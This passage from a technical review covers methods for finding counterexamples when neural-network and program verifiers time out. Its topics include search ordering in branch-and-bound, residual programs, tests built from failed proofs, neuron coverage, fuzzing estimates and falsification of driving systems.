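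The tools differ in how closely they follow the score. ABONN, a verifier by Fukuda and colleagues, uses Monte Carlo tree search. At each fork, it adds a bonus to the scores of branches it has explored little, so even unpromising ones get searched. In tests on 552 problems, ABONN was up to 15.2 times faster than existing verifiers on handwritten digits (MNIST) and up to 24.7 times faster on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10).

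Oliva has two versions. The greedy one always opens the subproblem with the highest score. The other is based on simulated annealing, an optimisation method that makes many random choices at first and fewer over time. At each fork, it picks a branch at random with probability exp(−d/T). Here d is the difference between the two scores, and T is a "temperature" that starts at 1 and falls by 1 percent per round. With d = 0.2, it takes the lower-scoring branch about 41 percent of the time at first and less than 1 percent of the time after 300 rounds.

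Zhang, Bandara and colleagues compared both versions with a plain branch-and-bound verifier that handles subproblems in the order in which they arise, and with α,β-CROWN. Each tool had 1,000 seconds per problem. The numbers of problems solved, whether by proof or by counterexample, were:

| Network | Problems | In order of arrival | α,β-CROWN | Oliva, greedy | Oliva, annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
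| MNIST, 2 layers | 100 | 96 | 87 | 95 | 99 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 78 | 65 | 44 | 67 | 53 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 173 | 42 | 58 | 154 | 159 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 196 | 40 | 63 | 131 | 112 |
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 143 | 33 | 55 | 92 | 87 |
| All | 690 | 276 | 307 | 539 | 510 |

The greedy version's median speedup over the plain verifier was 2.2 times, and its largest was 81 times. The speedups near 80 times come from problems on which the plain verifier used its full 1,000 seconds, so they depend partly on the time limit.

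Because the annealing version makes random choices, it is worth running more than once. On 34 violated problems, it often found a counterexample where ABONN found none within the time limit. On one of these problems, ABONN failed even with extra time, while repeated runs of Oliva succeeded. Repeated runs also use more computation, so the comparison is not quite equal.

### Do the gains come only from violated instances?

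When a property holds, the search order should not affect the number of subproblems. Oliva and the plain verifier use the same relaxation and the same rule for choosing ReLUs, so they produce the same tree, and a proof has to close every branch. As expected, Oliva took about as long as the plain verifier on these problems, since computing the scores takes hardly any time compared with computing the bounds. On two of the CIFAR-10 networks, Oliva was typically 2.5 to 3 times faster on violated problems that both tools solved.

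By the same argument, the 271 problems that the greedy version solved and the plain verifier did not must be violated ones, except for a few whose proofs finished close to the time limit. The way Zhang, Bandara and colleagues chose the problems probably increased the number of violated ones. For each image, they adjusted the size of the perturbation until the verifier had to split at least once, lowering it after a violation and raising it after a proof. This tends to select perturbations near the size at which the classifier starts to fail.

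Following the score can also make the search much slower when the property is violated. In the worst case, on the larger MNIST network, greedy Oliva took about 50 times as long as the plain verifier. A different order can't delay a proof that much, so this was presumably a violated problem where the score favoured a loose branch, as in the example with w = 3.

The plain verifier is also a fairly weak baseline. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that verifiers typically take the worst bound first. If so, many of them already do most of what Oliva does. Oliva with λ = 0 ranks subproblems by the bound alone. In a test on 25 problems for the Wide network, the average speed-up over the plain verifier ranged from 3.39 to 4.69 as λ varied between 0 and 1. Ranking by the bound alone therefore gave a speed-up of at least 3.39, and the depth term increased that by at most about 38%.

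α,β-CROWN is a stronger competitor, but the comparison is hard to interpret, because that tool relies on graphics processors and Zhang, Bandara and colleagues describe a test machine with an eight-core main processor. A later comparison on the same kinds of network came out differently. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, gave both tools 500 problems with the same time limit. α,β-CROWN proved 364 and found counterexamples for 7, while Oliva proved 284 and found counterexamples for 44. Oliva's ordering can't explain the 80 missing proofs. A more likely cause is its relaxation, which requires a linear programming solver and is slow to compute.

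The 44 counterexamples are more interesting for someone with a list of undecided cases. If both tools are sound, α,β-CROWN cannot have proved any of these 44 properties, and it found at most 7 of the violations. At least 37 of its 129 undecided problems therefore had counterexamples, and a search guided by the bounds found each one within 1,000 seconds. Neither comparison includes a long run of PGD or AutoAttack on the same problems, so it is unclear how many of the 37 needed the bounds. Of these methods, only BaB-Attack has a test designed to answer that question.

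### Choosing the next split

Changing the order leaves the tree as it is, so it can't shorten a proof. Choosing a different ReLU to split on changes the tree and can help whether or not the property holds. Li and colleagues use the spurious counterexample to choose the ReLU. They adapt *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*, a technique from program verification that uses each false alarm to find where the over-estimate needs more detail.

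They illustrate the idea with two ReLUs that affect y equally. The input of ReLU A ranges from −2 to 18 and that of ReLU B from −4 to 4. A rule that picks the widest range would split A. But suppose the input of A is 8 and that of B is 0 at the spurious counterexample. The upper line of the triangle relaxation, u(z − l)/(u − l), then allows A to output 9 when its true output is 8, and B to output 2 when its true output is 0. The error at the point that blocked the proof is twice as large for B, so the verifier should split B.

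The full method, DRG-BaB, multiplies this error by the ReLU's influence on the verifier's bound and splits the ReLU with the highest product. It considers only ReLUs whose output lowers the bound. The relaxation uses the upper line for these ReLUs, and since that line depends only on l and u, splitting is the main way to tighten it. The other ReLUs use the lower line, and α-CROWN can adjust its slope without a split.

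Li and colleagues built DRG-BaB into α,β-CROWN and compared it with two existing rules. BaBSR estimates from the current bounds how much each split would help. FSB tries out a number of splits before it chooses one, which takes longer per split. The table gives the mean number of branches with the median in brackets, and the mean time:

| Benchmark | BaBSR | DRG-BaB | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (1), 9.8 s | 8 (0), 7.1 s | 6 (0), 10.3 s |
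| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (5), 25.2 s | 52,884 (4), 30.9 s | 19,768 (3), 19.6 s |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (52), 40.7 s | 48,757 (50), 29.4 s | 34,936 (32), 26.1 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 (0), 8.5 s | 996 (0), 9.6 s | 651 (0), 8.4 s |

The results are mixed. On the Deep network, DRG-BaB needed far fewer branches than BaBSR on average, although the medians show that most of these problems needed hardly any splitting under either rule. On the Wide network, it was at least as fast as BaBSR on 93 percent of the problems, but a few very large trees made its mean worse. FSB needed the fewest branches on all four benchmarks and the least time on three. Li and colleagues don't report violated and safe problems separately, so it's unclear whether the method finds counterexamples sooner or mainly shortens proofs.

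They also measured how much the spurious counterexample itself contributes by computing the errors at the centre of the region instead. The mean number of branches rose from 8 to 11 on the Deep network and from 52,884 to 79,847 on the Wide one. Replacing the verifier's measure of influence with the network's gradient raised the mean on the Deep network much further, to more than 300,000. The spurious counterexample helps, but the coefficients that the verifier computes along with its bound matter more.

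### Jumping ahead in the tree

Ren and colleagues use the bounds to save work within a single branch. As the verifier fixes more ReLUs along a path down the tree, the bound usually rises until it becomes positive and the verifier closes the path. They call the depth at which this happens the boundary point of the path, and the boundary points of all paths form the *verdict boundary*. An ordinary verifier reaches each boundary point one split at a time and computes a bound at every step.

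Their tool, BMiner, treats the bounds along the path as a nearly sorted list and looks for the first positive one. One version tries depths at exponentially growing distances until it finds a positive bound, then narrows down the position by repeated halving. The other version extrapolates from the bounds it has already computed. If the bound is −2.0 at the top of the tree and −1.2 after 4 splits, it has risen by 0.2 per split and should reach 0 after 10, so BMiner fixes 10 ReLUs at once, checks the bound there, and corrects the estimate if necessary. After closing a path, BMiner still has to deal with all the side branches it passed on the way down.

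The method depends on the bound rising steadily, which α,β-CROWN does not guarantee because it adjusts its relaxation again for each subproblem. Ren and colleagues checked this on five networks. On four of them, at least 97 percent of the paths had a bound that never fell. On the larger MNIST network, only 72 percent did, but most of the falls were small and local.

On the 500 problems above, the extrapolating version took 17 to 29 percent less time on average than α,β-CROWN, depending on the network. The exponential version saved only about 4 percent. The savings come from long paths. When nearly all paths are short, jumping ahead overshoots, and in the worst case the extrapolating version took 16.7 percent longer.

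Verdict boundaries help mainly with proofs. A path that leads to a violation has no boundary point, because its bound stays negative however many ReLUs the verifier fixes. The extrapolating version proved 373 of the 500 properties, 9 more than α,β-CROWN, and found 12 counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 7 and Oliva found 44. Each additional proof still helps a later search by removing a case that has no counterexample. Ren and colleagues suggest, as future work, combining BMiner with a search for counterexamples and a better order of paths.

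## How are programs tested only where a verifier failed?

Verifiers for ordinary programs also run out of time and memory, and they usually discard whatever they had proved. Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues (2012), in *Conditional Model Checking*, proposed that a verifier should always output a *condition* describing the part of the program it has covered. The program meets its specification as long as it stays within the condition. The condition is "true" if the proof is complete, and narrower if the verifier times out. A second tool can use the condition to work only on the part of the program that the verifier didn't cover.

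In Beyer and colleagues' implementation, the condition is an automaton, a diagram whose arrows follow the steps of the program. Every path that the verifier has fully proved leads to a safe state, where the second tool can stop. They tested this with two analyses, one that tracks the exact values of variables and one that tracks logical relations between them. Running the first for 100 seconds and then starting the second from scratch solved 67 programs. Passing the condition from the first to the second solved 75 and took 56 percent as long. On seven programs, the large condition slowed the second analysis, which failed even though it had succeeded without the condition.

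They also suggested giving the condition to a test generator. Czech, Jakobs and Wehrheim developed this idea in *Just Test What You Cannot Verify!* (2015). They combine the program and the condition into a *residual program*, which keeps the unproved executions and leaves out proved ones. Existing test generators can run on it unchanged because it is an ordinary program.

### A ten-line example

Suppose that input() returns a whole number from −1,000 to 1,000:

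```
 1  int x = input();
 2  int y;
 3  if (x <= 0) {
 4      y = 1 - x;
 5  }
 6  else {
 7      y = x*x - 8*x + 15;
 8  }
 9  assert(y > 0);
10  return y;
```

The property is the assertion on line 9. Many verifiers handle only linear arithmetic and treat x*x as an unknown number. Such a verifier can prove the first branch, because 1 − x is at least 1 when x ≤ 0, but it gets no answer for the second. Its condition sends the first branch to the safe state and leaves the second open. The residual program is:

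```
 1  int x = input();
 2  int y;
 3  if (x <= 0) {
 4      ;
 5  }
 6  else {
 7      y = x*x - 8*x + 15;
 8      assert(y > 0);
 9  }
```

The assertion has moved into the second branch, so no test checks it again for x ≤ 0. Czech and colleagues used the test generator KLEE, which relies on *symbolic execution*. It treats the input as a symbol, collects the conditions along each path and uses a solver to find an input that meets them. Here the solver would look for an x above 0 with x² − 8x + 15 ≤ 0. The solutions 3, 4 and 5 are all counterexamples. A random tester would gain less from the pruning, which raises the share of inputs that violate the property only from 0.15 percent (3 of 2,001) to 0.3 percent (3 of 1,000).

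Czech and colleagues also built residual programs by *slicing*, which deletes every statement that cannot affect an unproved assertion. Slicing doesn't help in the example because both branches set y. It works better when a program has several assertions and the verifier has fully proved some of them.

Neither method loses a violation if the condition is correct. Czech and colleagues prove that the original program is safe if the residual one is. *Reducer-Based Construction of Conditional Verifiers* (Beyer, Jakobs and colleagues, 2018) later gave a general definition, which requires a residual program to contain every execution outside the condition and no execution that the original lacks. The unchanged program also meets this definition, so a correct residual program is not necessarily useful.

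To measure the benefit, Czech and colleagues stopped the verifier CPAchecker early on seven C programs and used KLEE to test the parts it had not verified. The table shows the five larger programs. Times are in seconds and include the partial verification. The numbers in brackets are tests generated.

| Program | Full verification | Test whole program | Residual from condition | Slice | Both methods |
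|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| search | 7.55 | 5.51 (14) | 5.73 (17) | 5.73 (14) | 5.29 (8) |
| sort | 16.28 | 11.88 (19) | 12.94 (19) | 12.32 (15) | 13.61 (14) |
| get_tag | 9.71 | 4.71 (16) | 4.64 (8) | 5.10 (6) | 5.35 (8) |
| mim7to8 | 21.58 | 20.80 (48) | 23.18 (79) | 17.07 (28) | 20.16 (48) |
| esc_uri | 72.07 | 50.56 (29) | 52.50 (51) | 51.35 (26) | 53.61 (38) |

Slicing never increased the number of tests, but testing the whole program was still fastest for four of the seven programs. Testing all of esc_uri took only 0.65 seconds after the partial proof, so slicing could save almost no time. On mim7to8, testing took longer and slicing saved time. The residual program built from the condition often needed more tests than the original because the verifier had unrolled loops, creating several copies of the same code.

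The only errors in the programs were arithmetic overflows, so the experiment measures effort and cannot show whether pruning helps testers find more violations. The overflows do reveal a weakness, because CPAchecker assumed that they never happen and KLEE found them only if they were in the part of the program it received.

### Proofs that rest on an assumption

The ten-line program has the same weakness if x can be any 32-bit integer. For the two lowest values of x, 1 − x is too large to store, and on most machines it wraps round to a negative number. A verifier that ignores overflow wrongly marks the first branch as proved, so testing the residual program misses two real violations.

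Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz, in *Guiding Dynamic Symbolic Execution toward Unverified Program Executions* (2016), annotate the program with each assumption the verifier makes. Their main example is a method that adds a deposit to an account balance if the amount is between 1 and 50,000 and otherwise sends it for review. An assertion at the end requires that the balance has not fallen. Microsoft's analyser Clousot verifies the assertion only by assuming that the addition doesn't overflow.

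Their tool adds a variable `a` that is true as long as this assumption holds. It then inserts the statement `assume not a` at the start of the review branch and just before the addition. A test generator aborts any run that reaches such a statement while `a` is true, because Clousot has already covered that run. It also passes the condition to its solver, so later tests avoid the same part of the program. The generator would otherwise try six paths through the method, plus all the paths through the methods it calls. With this guidance, it only has to test the overflow, which is the bug.

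This pruning does nothing if a later assertion is completely unverified, since any run might then fail. For such cases, Christakis and colleagues added a second instruction that makes the generator try the runs with broken assumptions first and the others later.

They tested 101 C# methods with Clousot and the test generator Pex. Compared with a version that recorded the assumptions but did not use them for pruning or ordering, the combined method had these effects:

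| | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Failing tests | 145 | 150 |
| Passing tests of unverified executions | 191 | 210 |
| Redundant tests | 301 | 175 |
| Testing time on 72 comparable methods | 210 s | 100 s |

The guidance cut testing time by about half, not counting Clousot's own analysis, which took 1.9 seconds per method on average. It produced only five more failing tests, and some failing tests may not reveal bugs, because Pex tests each method in isolation and can supply inputs that the full program never would. The evidence that the guidance saves effort is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it finds more violations.

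Christakis and colleagues criticise residual programs because such programs can differ a lot from the original and take a long time to build. But their method records results for each assertion, while a condition records them for each path. In the ten-line program, the assertion on line 9 is unverified as a whole, so their pruning would keep both branches.

An alarm from an analyser can also guide a test generator. In *Combining Static Analysis Error Traces with Dynamic Symbolic Execution*, Busse, Gharat and colleagues start from a partial path that the analyser flags as suspicious. Their tool first explores the paths that follow it most closely.

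### Turning the failed proof into a test

A prover sometimes has a candidate counterexample already but reports only that a property "might be violated". Huang and Meyer (2022), in *A failed proof can yield a useful test*, built Proof2Test to turn this candidate into a test that a programmer can run. It works with AutoProof, a verifier for the language Eiffel. Eiffel programs contain contracts, which state what must be true before a routine runs (the precondition) and what it guarantees afterwards (the postcondition). Proof2Test works as follows:

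1. AutoProof writes a formula saying that the precondition and the code together guarantee the postcondition. It negates the formula and passes it to a solver.
2. If no values satisfy the negated formula, the proof succeeds. If the solver finds some, they describe a run that would break the contract.
3. Proof2Test reads the solver's output, which is hundreds of lines long, and extracts the input values at the start of that run.
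4. It writes a test that sets up these values and calls the routine. Eiffel checks the contracts while the test runs.

In one example, a routine should return the largest element of an array, but its loop stops one element too early. Proof2Test turns the failed proof into a test on an array containing 0 and 8. The routine returns 0, so the test fails, and the programmer can watch the loop stop before it reaches the 8.

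Huang and Meyer ran the tool on 49 faulty versions of nine small programs. Each version had one deliberate error in its code or contracts. Of the 49 generated tests, 37 failed as intended and 12 passed. Generating a test took less than a third of a second on average.

Huang and Meyer traced all 12 passing tests to incomplete specifications. When one routine calls another, the prover uses only the called routine's contract, while the test runs that routine's code. Suppose the called routine squares a number, but its contract guarantees only that the result is an integer. The prover then allows the square of 3 to be −5, and the solver may build its counterexample on that. The real code returns 9, so the test passes, which shows that the counterexample is spurious. A weak contract therefore acts like a loose relaxation of a network. The same can happen with loops, because the prover uses only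 what the programmer has written about the loop's effect.

No test can fail if the code meets its contract and the prover only lacks the information to prove it. In other cases a failing test exists, but the tool can't find it. The solver may time out before producing any values, or its values may come from a spurious run while a real violation lies elsewhere. Proof2Test also doesn't support some Eiffel features, such as generic classes, and may generate tests that don't compile for code that uses them. A passing test therefore doesn't settle whether the code is correct, though it often shows which contract needs more detail. The 37 failures out of 49 don't predict the success rate on other code, because all these programs had a planted error.

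Huang, Meyer and Oriol (2026), in *Combining Tests and Proofs for Better Software Verification*, review later work. One improvement repeats the proof attempt to get smaller counterexamples. For the array routine, this reduced the solver's array from 11,800 elements to two. Of 125 values shrunk in this way, 108 ended up between −2 and 2. Another tool, Proof2Fix, looks for what several counterexamples have in common, proposes repairs and keeps those that the prover accepts. In a test on 80 failed proofs, it found a repair that passed the prover in 82.5 percent of cases, but a repair that programmers approved in only 37.5 percent. A prover can accept a repair that weakens the contract or otherwise misses what the programmer wanted.

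The same group also makes proofs fail on purpose. *Seeding Contradiction* (2023) inserts a statement that is always false into a branch. The prover cannot prove it, and the counterexample it returns is an input that reaches the branch. With one such statement in every branch, the method generates tests for every reachable branch. According to Huang and colleagues, this takes about half a second for a typical small program, about 50 times faster than the symbolic execution tool IntelliTest, the successor to Pex.

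In the ten-line program, seeding might produce the tests x = 0 and x = 1. They execute both branches, but both pass because y is 1 when x = 0 and 8 when x = 1. Tests that execute every line can still miss the inputs 3, 4 and 5.

### Coverage-guided fuzzing

*Coverage* is the share of some set of test goals, such as the branches of a program, that the tests have reached. *Coverage-guided fuzzing* uses it to steer a random search:

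1. Start with a pool of inputs.
2. Pick one, change it at random and run the program on the result.
3. If the run reaches a branch that no earlier run reached, add the new input to the pool.
4. Repeat, and report any run that crashes or violates an assertion.

The pool lets the search progress in stages. If a bug lies behind three nested conditions, an input that passes the first one stays in the pool, and a changed version of it may later pass the second. AFL-fuzz popularised this approach. It is one of the test generators that Beyer, Jakobs and colleagues combined with residual programs.

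Branch coverage is of little use for neural networks because their code performs almost the same operations for every input. Pei, Cao and colleagues therefore introduced *neuron coverage* in *DeepXplore* (2017). A neuron counts as covered once its output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. TensorFuzz, the mutation tool that Shriver and colleagues compared with attacks, instead keeps an input if it produces internal values far from those seen before.

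Tests can reach full neuron coverage on the network from the first section without finding a violation. With c = 0.9, the network computes y = 0.9 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), and the property y > 0 fails when |x| ≥ 0.9. The tests x = 0.5 and x = −0.5 each activate one of the two ReLUs, so together they reach 100 percent neuron coverage with a threshold of 0. But y = 0.4 on both tests, so neither violates the property.

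Experiments on real networks have raised similar doubts. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Zenan Li and colleagues, 2019) found no strong correlation between the coverage of a set of natural test inputs and the number of misclassified inputs in it. Earlier studies had reported that coverage rose when adversarial examples were added, but the paper attributes much of this apparent success to the adversarial search itself. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues extended existing attacks with a term that rewards higher neuron coverage. The resulting test sets revealed fewer defects, looked less natural and favoured certain output labels.

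One reply is that the measure is too coarse. *DeepGauge* (2018) divides the range of each neuron's output into sections and counts how many the tests reach. If each ReLU in the small network has ten equal sections between 0 and 1, full coverage requires an input with |x| of at least 0.9, which violates the property. But this works only because the violation depends on one neuron at a time. In a larger network, a violation usually depends on a combination of many neurons, and the tests can reach every section of every neuron's range without producing that combination. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023) therefore measure how the outputs of a whole layer vary together, and report that this reflects the diversity of a test set better and helps find more errors.

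Another reply is that coverage helps steer a search even if the final percentage means little. In Shriver and colleagues' comparison, TensorFuzz's results support this for the small ACAS Xu networks but not for the image-based DAVE networks.

Newer results for ordinary programs are more favourable to detailed coverage measures. Huang and colleagues report that tests found 12.2 percent more bugs than under branch coverage when they met a criterion from aviation, which requires showing that each part of a compound condition can change the outcome. Unrolling loops five times improved on branch coverage by 14.5 percent and uncovered 86.1 percent of all faults in their programs. These programs were small, and the extra requirements probably helped because programmers often make mistakes in conditions and loop limits. A trained network has no comparable places where errors tend to occur, so the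 results may not carry over.

### Coverage of the undecided part

Coverage is usually measured on the whole program, including the parts that a verifier has already proved. For ordinary programs, a tester can easily exclude those parts by measuring coverage on the residual program, which contains what is left to verify. *Conditional Testing* (2019) does something similar between test generators. The second generator receives the goals that the first one reached and a program reduced to what matters for the remaining goals, so it can focus on those.

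Some of the remaining goals may be unreachable, which would keep coverage below 100 percent however long the tests run. If a prover can prove an always-false assertion inserted in a branch, no input reaches that branch, and the tester can exclude that branch from the coverage count.

For a network, the natural goals to cover are the subproblems that branch and bound leaves open. A subproblem is covered if it contains a tested input. In the small network, two subproblems remain open after the cuts at ±0.875, so one test in each gives full coverage. The property is violated on 80 percent of each subproblem, so one random test in each would find at least one violation 96 percent of the time.

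This is harder on a large network. When the subproblems come from splitting on ReLUs, a test input has to give dozens of units the right signs, and such an input can be hard to find. Empty subproblems would also keep coverage below 100 percent, and even full coverage would mean only one test per subproblem. The verifier's bounds show which ReLUs can still take either sign within a subproblem, so a neuron-based measure could count only those. Whether such a measure would predict violations better than ordinary neuron coverage is an open question.

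### The discovery probability

A tester who has run a fuzzer for a long time also wants to know how much more it is likely to find. The *discovery probability* is the chance that the fuzzer's next input will show a behaviour that no earlier input showed. A behaviour can be anything the tester records about a run, such as the path through a program or the set of active ReLUs. To estimate this probability, *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) adapts methods that ecologists use to judge how many species they have yet to see.

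The simplest estimate of the chance that the next input shows a new behaviour is f₁/n, where n is the number of inputs run so far and f₁ is the number of behaviours that occurred exactly once. If we pick one of the n inputs at random and treat it as the last to run, its behaviour was new if no other input showed it, which is true for f₁ of the n inputs.

Suppose a fuzzer has run 10,000 inputs and triggered 312 different behaviours, 40 of them only once. The estimated chance that the next input triggers a new behaviour is 40/10,000, or one in 250. The 272 behaviours that occurred more than once don't affect the estimate.

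The estimate can also limit how likely a violation is. If the tester counts a violation as a separate behaviour and has seen none, a violation on the next input would be a new behaviour. Its probability is therefore no higher than the discovery probability, which is estimated here at about 0.4 percent, subject to error. This doesn't work if the tester records only which ReLUs are active, because a violating input can activate the same ones as a safe input.

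The result applies only to inputs from this fuzzer. Suppose a fuzzer tests the small network with random values of x between −0.5 and 0.5. It soon generates many inputs that activate both ReLUs, but none that violate the property. Its estimated discovery probability is 0, which is correct for the inputs it generates, but a tenth of the full region violates the property. Inputs in actual use may also be distributed quite differently from the fuzzer's.

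The estimate also assumes that the fuzzer draws all its inputs independently from one fixed distribution, as do the bounds from independent sampling covered later. A coverage-guided fuzzer violates this assumption because it adds inputs with new behaviour to its pool and changes them slightly. Many of the changed inputs show the same behaviour again, so a behaviour that was rare under the original distribution soon stops counting as seen only once.

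In the example, suppose the next 1,000 inputs are variations of the 40 inputs with rare behaviours. They repeat 30 of these behaviours and reveal 5 new ones, each once. Now f₁ = 15 and n = 11,000, so the estimate drops to 0.14 percent, even though 5 of the last 1,000 inputs, or 0.5 percent, revealed a new behaviour. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found the same bias in real fuzzing runs. The standard estimators substantially understated the discovery probability, so a tester relying on them would stop too early.

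A tester can avoid the bias by freezing the pool and generating a fresh batch of inputs without adding any of them to it. The share of that batch with behaviours not seen before directly estimates the frozen fuzzer's discovery probability. If the fuzzer resumes adapting, its discovery probability changes and the tester needs a new batch.

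## How are violations sought when the network is part of a larger system?

When a network is one component of a car or an aircraft, engineers mostly want to know whether the vehicle can crash, and a mistake by the network does not show that it can. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, studied an emergency-braking system that uses radar to detect obstacles within 30 metres and a camera with an image classifier to detect those further away. They found a picture of a car that the classifier Inception-v3 failed to recognise, but the car was only 4.88 metres away, where the system relies on radar, so the mistake had no effect. The system can also fail when the classifier makes no mistakes, for example if the vehicle it controls is going too fast to stop.

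A counterexample for the whole system is a complete run that ends in a violation. It consists of the starting conditions and everything the sensors receive during the run.

### Why a verifier can rarely cover the whole system

A colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million values, and a braking system receives many pictures in one run. Nobody has an exact definition of which pictures show a car, so even stating what the classifier should do is hard. Other parts of the system may exist only as a simulator or a supplier's software, which a verifier can run but not analyse.

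Verifying the system over time is also difficult because the network's output moves the vehicle, which changes the network's next input. A verifier has to over-estimate the states that the vehicle can reach after one step, pass that whole set through the network, and repeat this for every step. The error in each over-estimate carries into the next.

In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe how four tools performed on 12 benchmarks of this kind. The controllers are small and receive a few numbers instead of images. The cruise control one has five layers of 20 neurons, and its inputs are two settings, a distance and two speeds. One tool, CORA, verified 14 of 23 instances (one of them only for a smaller set of starting states), found violations in 7 and left 2 undecided. One undecided instance is a 40-second spacecraft docking manoeuvre. Simulated runs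 look stable, but CORA's over-estimate of the states the system can reach grows too large to prove anything.

For most benchmarks, CORA runs random simulations first and attempts a full proof only if none of them violates the property. For systems with cameras, searching through simulations is usually the only method available.

### A margin for a whole run

To search efficiently, a tool needs a number that shows how close a run came to a violation. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) is a language for stating how measured quantities must behave over time, and it supplies such a number. Suppose a car must always stay at least 5 metres from the obstacle ahead during a run of T seconds. In STL, this is

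G[0,T] (dist(t) ≥ 5),

where G means "at all times in this interval". The *robustness value* of a run is the smallest value of dist(t) − 5 at any time. It is positive if the car keeps its distance and negative if it comes too close. (It has nothing to do with the local robustness of an image classifier.)

If the distances in one run are 40, 24, 13, 8 and 7 metres, the margins are 35, 19, 8, 3 and 2, so the robustness value is 2. If the car starts faster and the distances are 40, 20, 9, 4 and 3 metres, the value is −2 and the run is a counterexample. A falsifier chooses the starting conditions, runs the simulation and computes the robustness value, then uses it to choose the next conditions, aiming for a value below 0. The value serves the same purpose as the violation margin of a network, except that a simulator usually provides no gradient.

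STL builds complex properties from simple ones. For a condition that must hold at some time in an interval, the robustness value is the largest margin over that interval. For two conditions joined by "and", it is the smaller of their two values. The units therefore matter, as they did for DroNet, although here the condition with the smaller numbers tends to determine the combined value.

### Searching only where the network's errors matter

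A falsifier can vary a car's speed and distance easily, but it cannot try all possible pictures as well. Dreossi and colleagues divide the search into two parts:

1. Replace the classifier with an ideal one that is always right. The pictures no longer matter, so the falsifier only has to vary quantities such as speed and distance. It divides their possible values into those where the property holds and those where it fails. The failures are already counterexamples, because they occur even with perfect perception.
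2. Replace the classifier with one that is always wrong, and divide the same values again.
3. Take the values where the property holds with the ideal classifier but fails with the always-wrong one. This is the *region of uncertainty*, where the network's errors can decide the outcome.
4. Search for misclassified pictures that belong to situations in this region. This step runs only the classifier, not the full simulation.
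5. Replay the misclassified pictures in the full simulation with the real classifier, and report the runs that violate the property.

If the last step finds no violation, the falsifier can update the region and repeat the search.

A simplified braking system shows how the first three steps work. Suppose that the car starts 50 metres from a stationary obstacle, brakes at 8 m/s² as soon as it detects the obstacle, and has radar with a range of 30 metres. At speed v it needs v²/16 metres to stop. If the camera works, the car has 50 metres for this, and otherwise 30:

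| Speed | Stopping distance | Camera always right | Camera always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 25 m | stops | stops |
| 25 m/s | 39 m | stops | crashes |
| 30 m/s | 56 m | crashes | crashes |

From this distance, the region of uncertainty runs from about 22 to 28 m/s. At lower speeds the radar is enough, and at higher speeds even a perfect camera is too late.

The network's errors outside this region can be ignored only if nothing the classifier does is worse than always being wrong. That seems reasonable for a braking system that needs to detect an obstacle. But a classifier that recognises the obstacle in some pictures and misses it in others could make a controller alternate between braking and accelerating, and neither the always-right nor the always-wrong replacement would reveal this. The region's boundaries are also approximate, because the falsifier finds them by sampling.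 Dreossi and colleagues suggest that the same scheme could support a proof if a verifier handled both simplified systems and another method covered the whole region of uncertainty. Such a proof would also have to show that no mixture of right and wrong answers is worse than both extremes.

### The emergency-braking study

Dreossi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that starts at up to 40 mph and up to 60 metres from a stationary vehicle. The property requires the distance between them to stay above 0. To search for misclassified pictures, they described each picture by three numbers: the other vehicle's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They classified 1,000 pictures spread evenly over these three dimensions and interpolated between the results to map where the classifier fails. On 300 random pictures, the map's predictions differed from the output of the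 classifier AlexNet 8.7 percent of the time.

According to the map, AlexNet tended to miss vehicles in the middle of the road and did better with vehicles in one of the lanes. Dreossi and colleagues then chose situations from the region of uncertainty and replayed them with misclassified pictures. For two of the crashes, they also moved the vehicle to the side, where AlexNet recognised it:

| Speed | Starting distance | Robustness value, vehicle missed | Robustness value, vehicle recognised |
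|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | −24.60 | |
| 27 mph | 45 m | −23.86 | 9.09 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | −24.38 | 12.41 |
| 28 mph | 50 m | 9.93 | |
| 24 mph | 35 m | 7.40 | |
| 25 mph | 45 m | 7.67 | |

In the first three situations the car crashes. The simulated car evidently keeps going after the collision, so the distance can be negative. The two repeated runs are good evidence that the classifier's error caused those crashes, because speed and distance stayed the same. In the last three situations the classifier also misses the vehicle, but the car stops in time. These examples are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate.

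The robustness values also jump. At 25 mph, moving the start from 45 to 40 metres lowers the value from 7.67 to −24.60. A falsifier that searches by gradually lowering the value would have little indication that such a jump was near.

In a second study, the car had to brake for cows in a driving simulator. The classifier was right on 95 percent of its validation pictures. Dreossi and colleagues varied the cow's position, its rotation and the amount of red in the picture, without first computing a region of uncertainty. They report that most of the misclassified pictures they then simulated led to a collision, but give no number.

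Both searches cover only the changes somebody thought to include. Three numbers can describe a darker picture or a vehicle further to the left, but not rain, an unfamiliar type of vehicle or an adversarial change to individual pixels.

### Training a network to stand in for the system

Attacks such as PGD need a gradient, and a simulator usually has none. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* gets around this by training a network to imitate the whole system, whether or not the system itself contains a network. The tool, FlexiFal, works as follows:

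1. It simulates the system from random starting states with random control inputs and records the state at regular intervals.
2. It trains a network to predict the state from the starting state, the control inputs and the time. For a navigation problem, this took 11.8 million data points and 3.6 hours of training.
3. It searches for an input for which the network predicts an unsafe state, using either attacks through DNNF or neural network verifiers.
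4. It runs the real simulation on any such input. If the real run is safe, the counterexample is spurious, so FlexiFal excludes that input and searches again.

The fourth step resembles the check for spurious counterexamples from a relaxation. But unlike a relaxation, the stand-in doesn't necessarily include every behavior of the system it replaces, and it may have learned a rare failure wrongly or not at all. The real system may therefore fail even if a verifier proves the stand-in safe.

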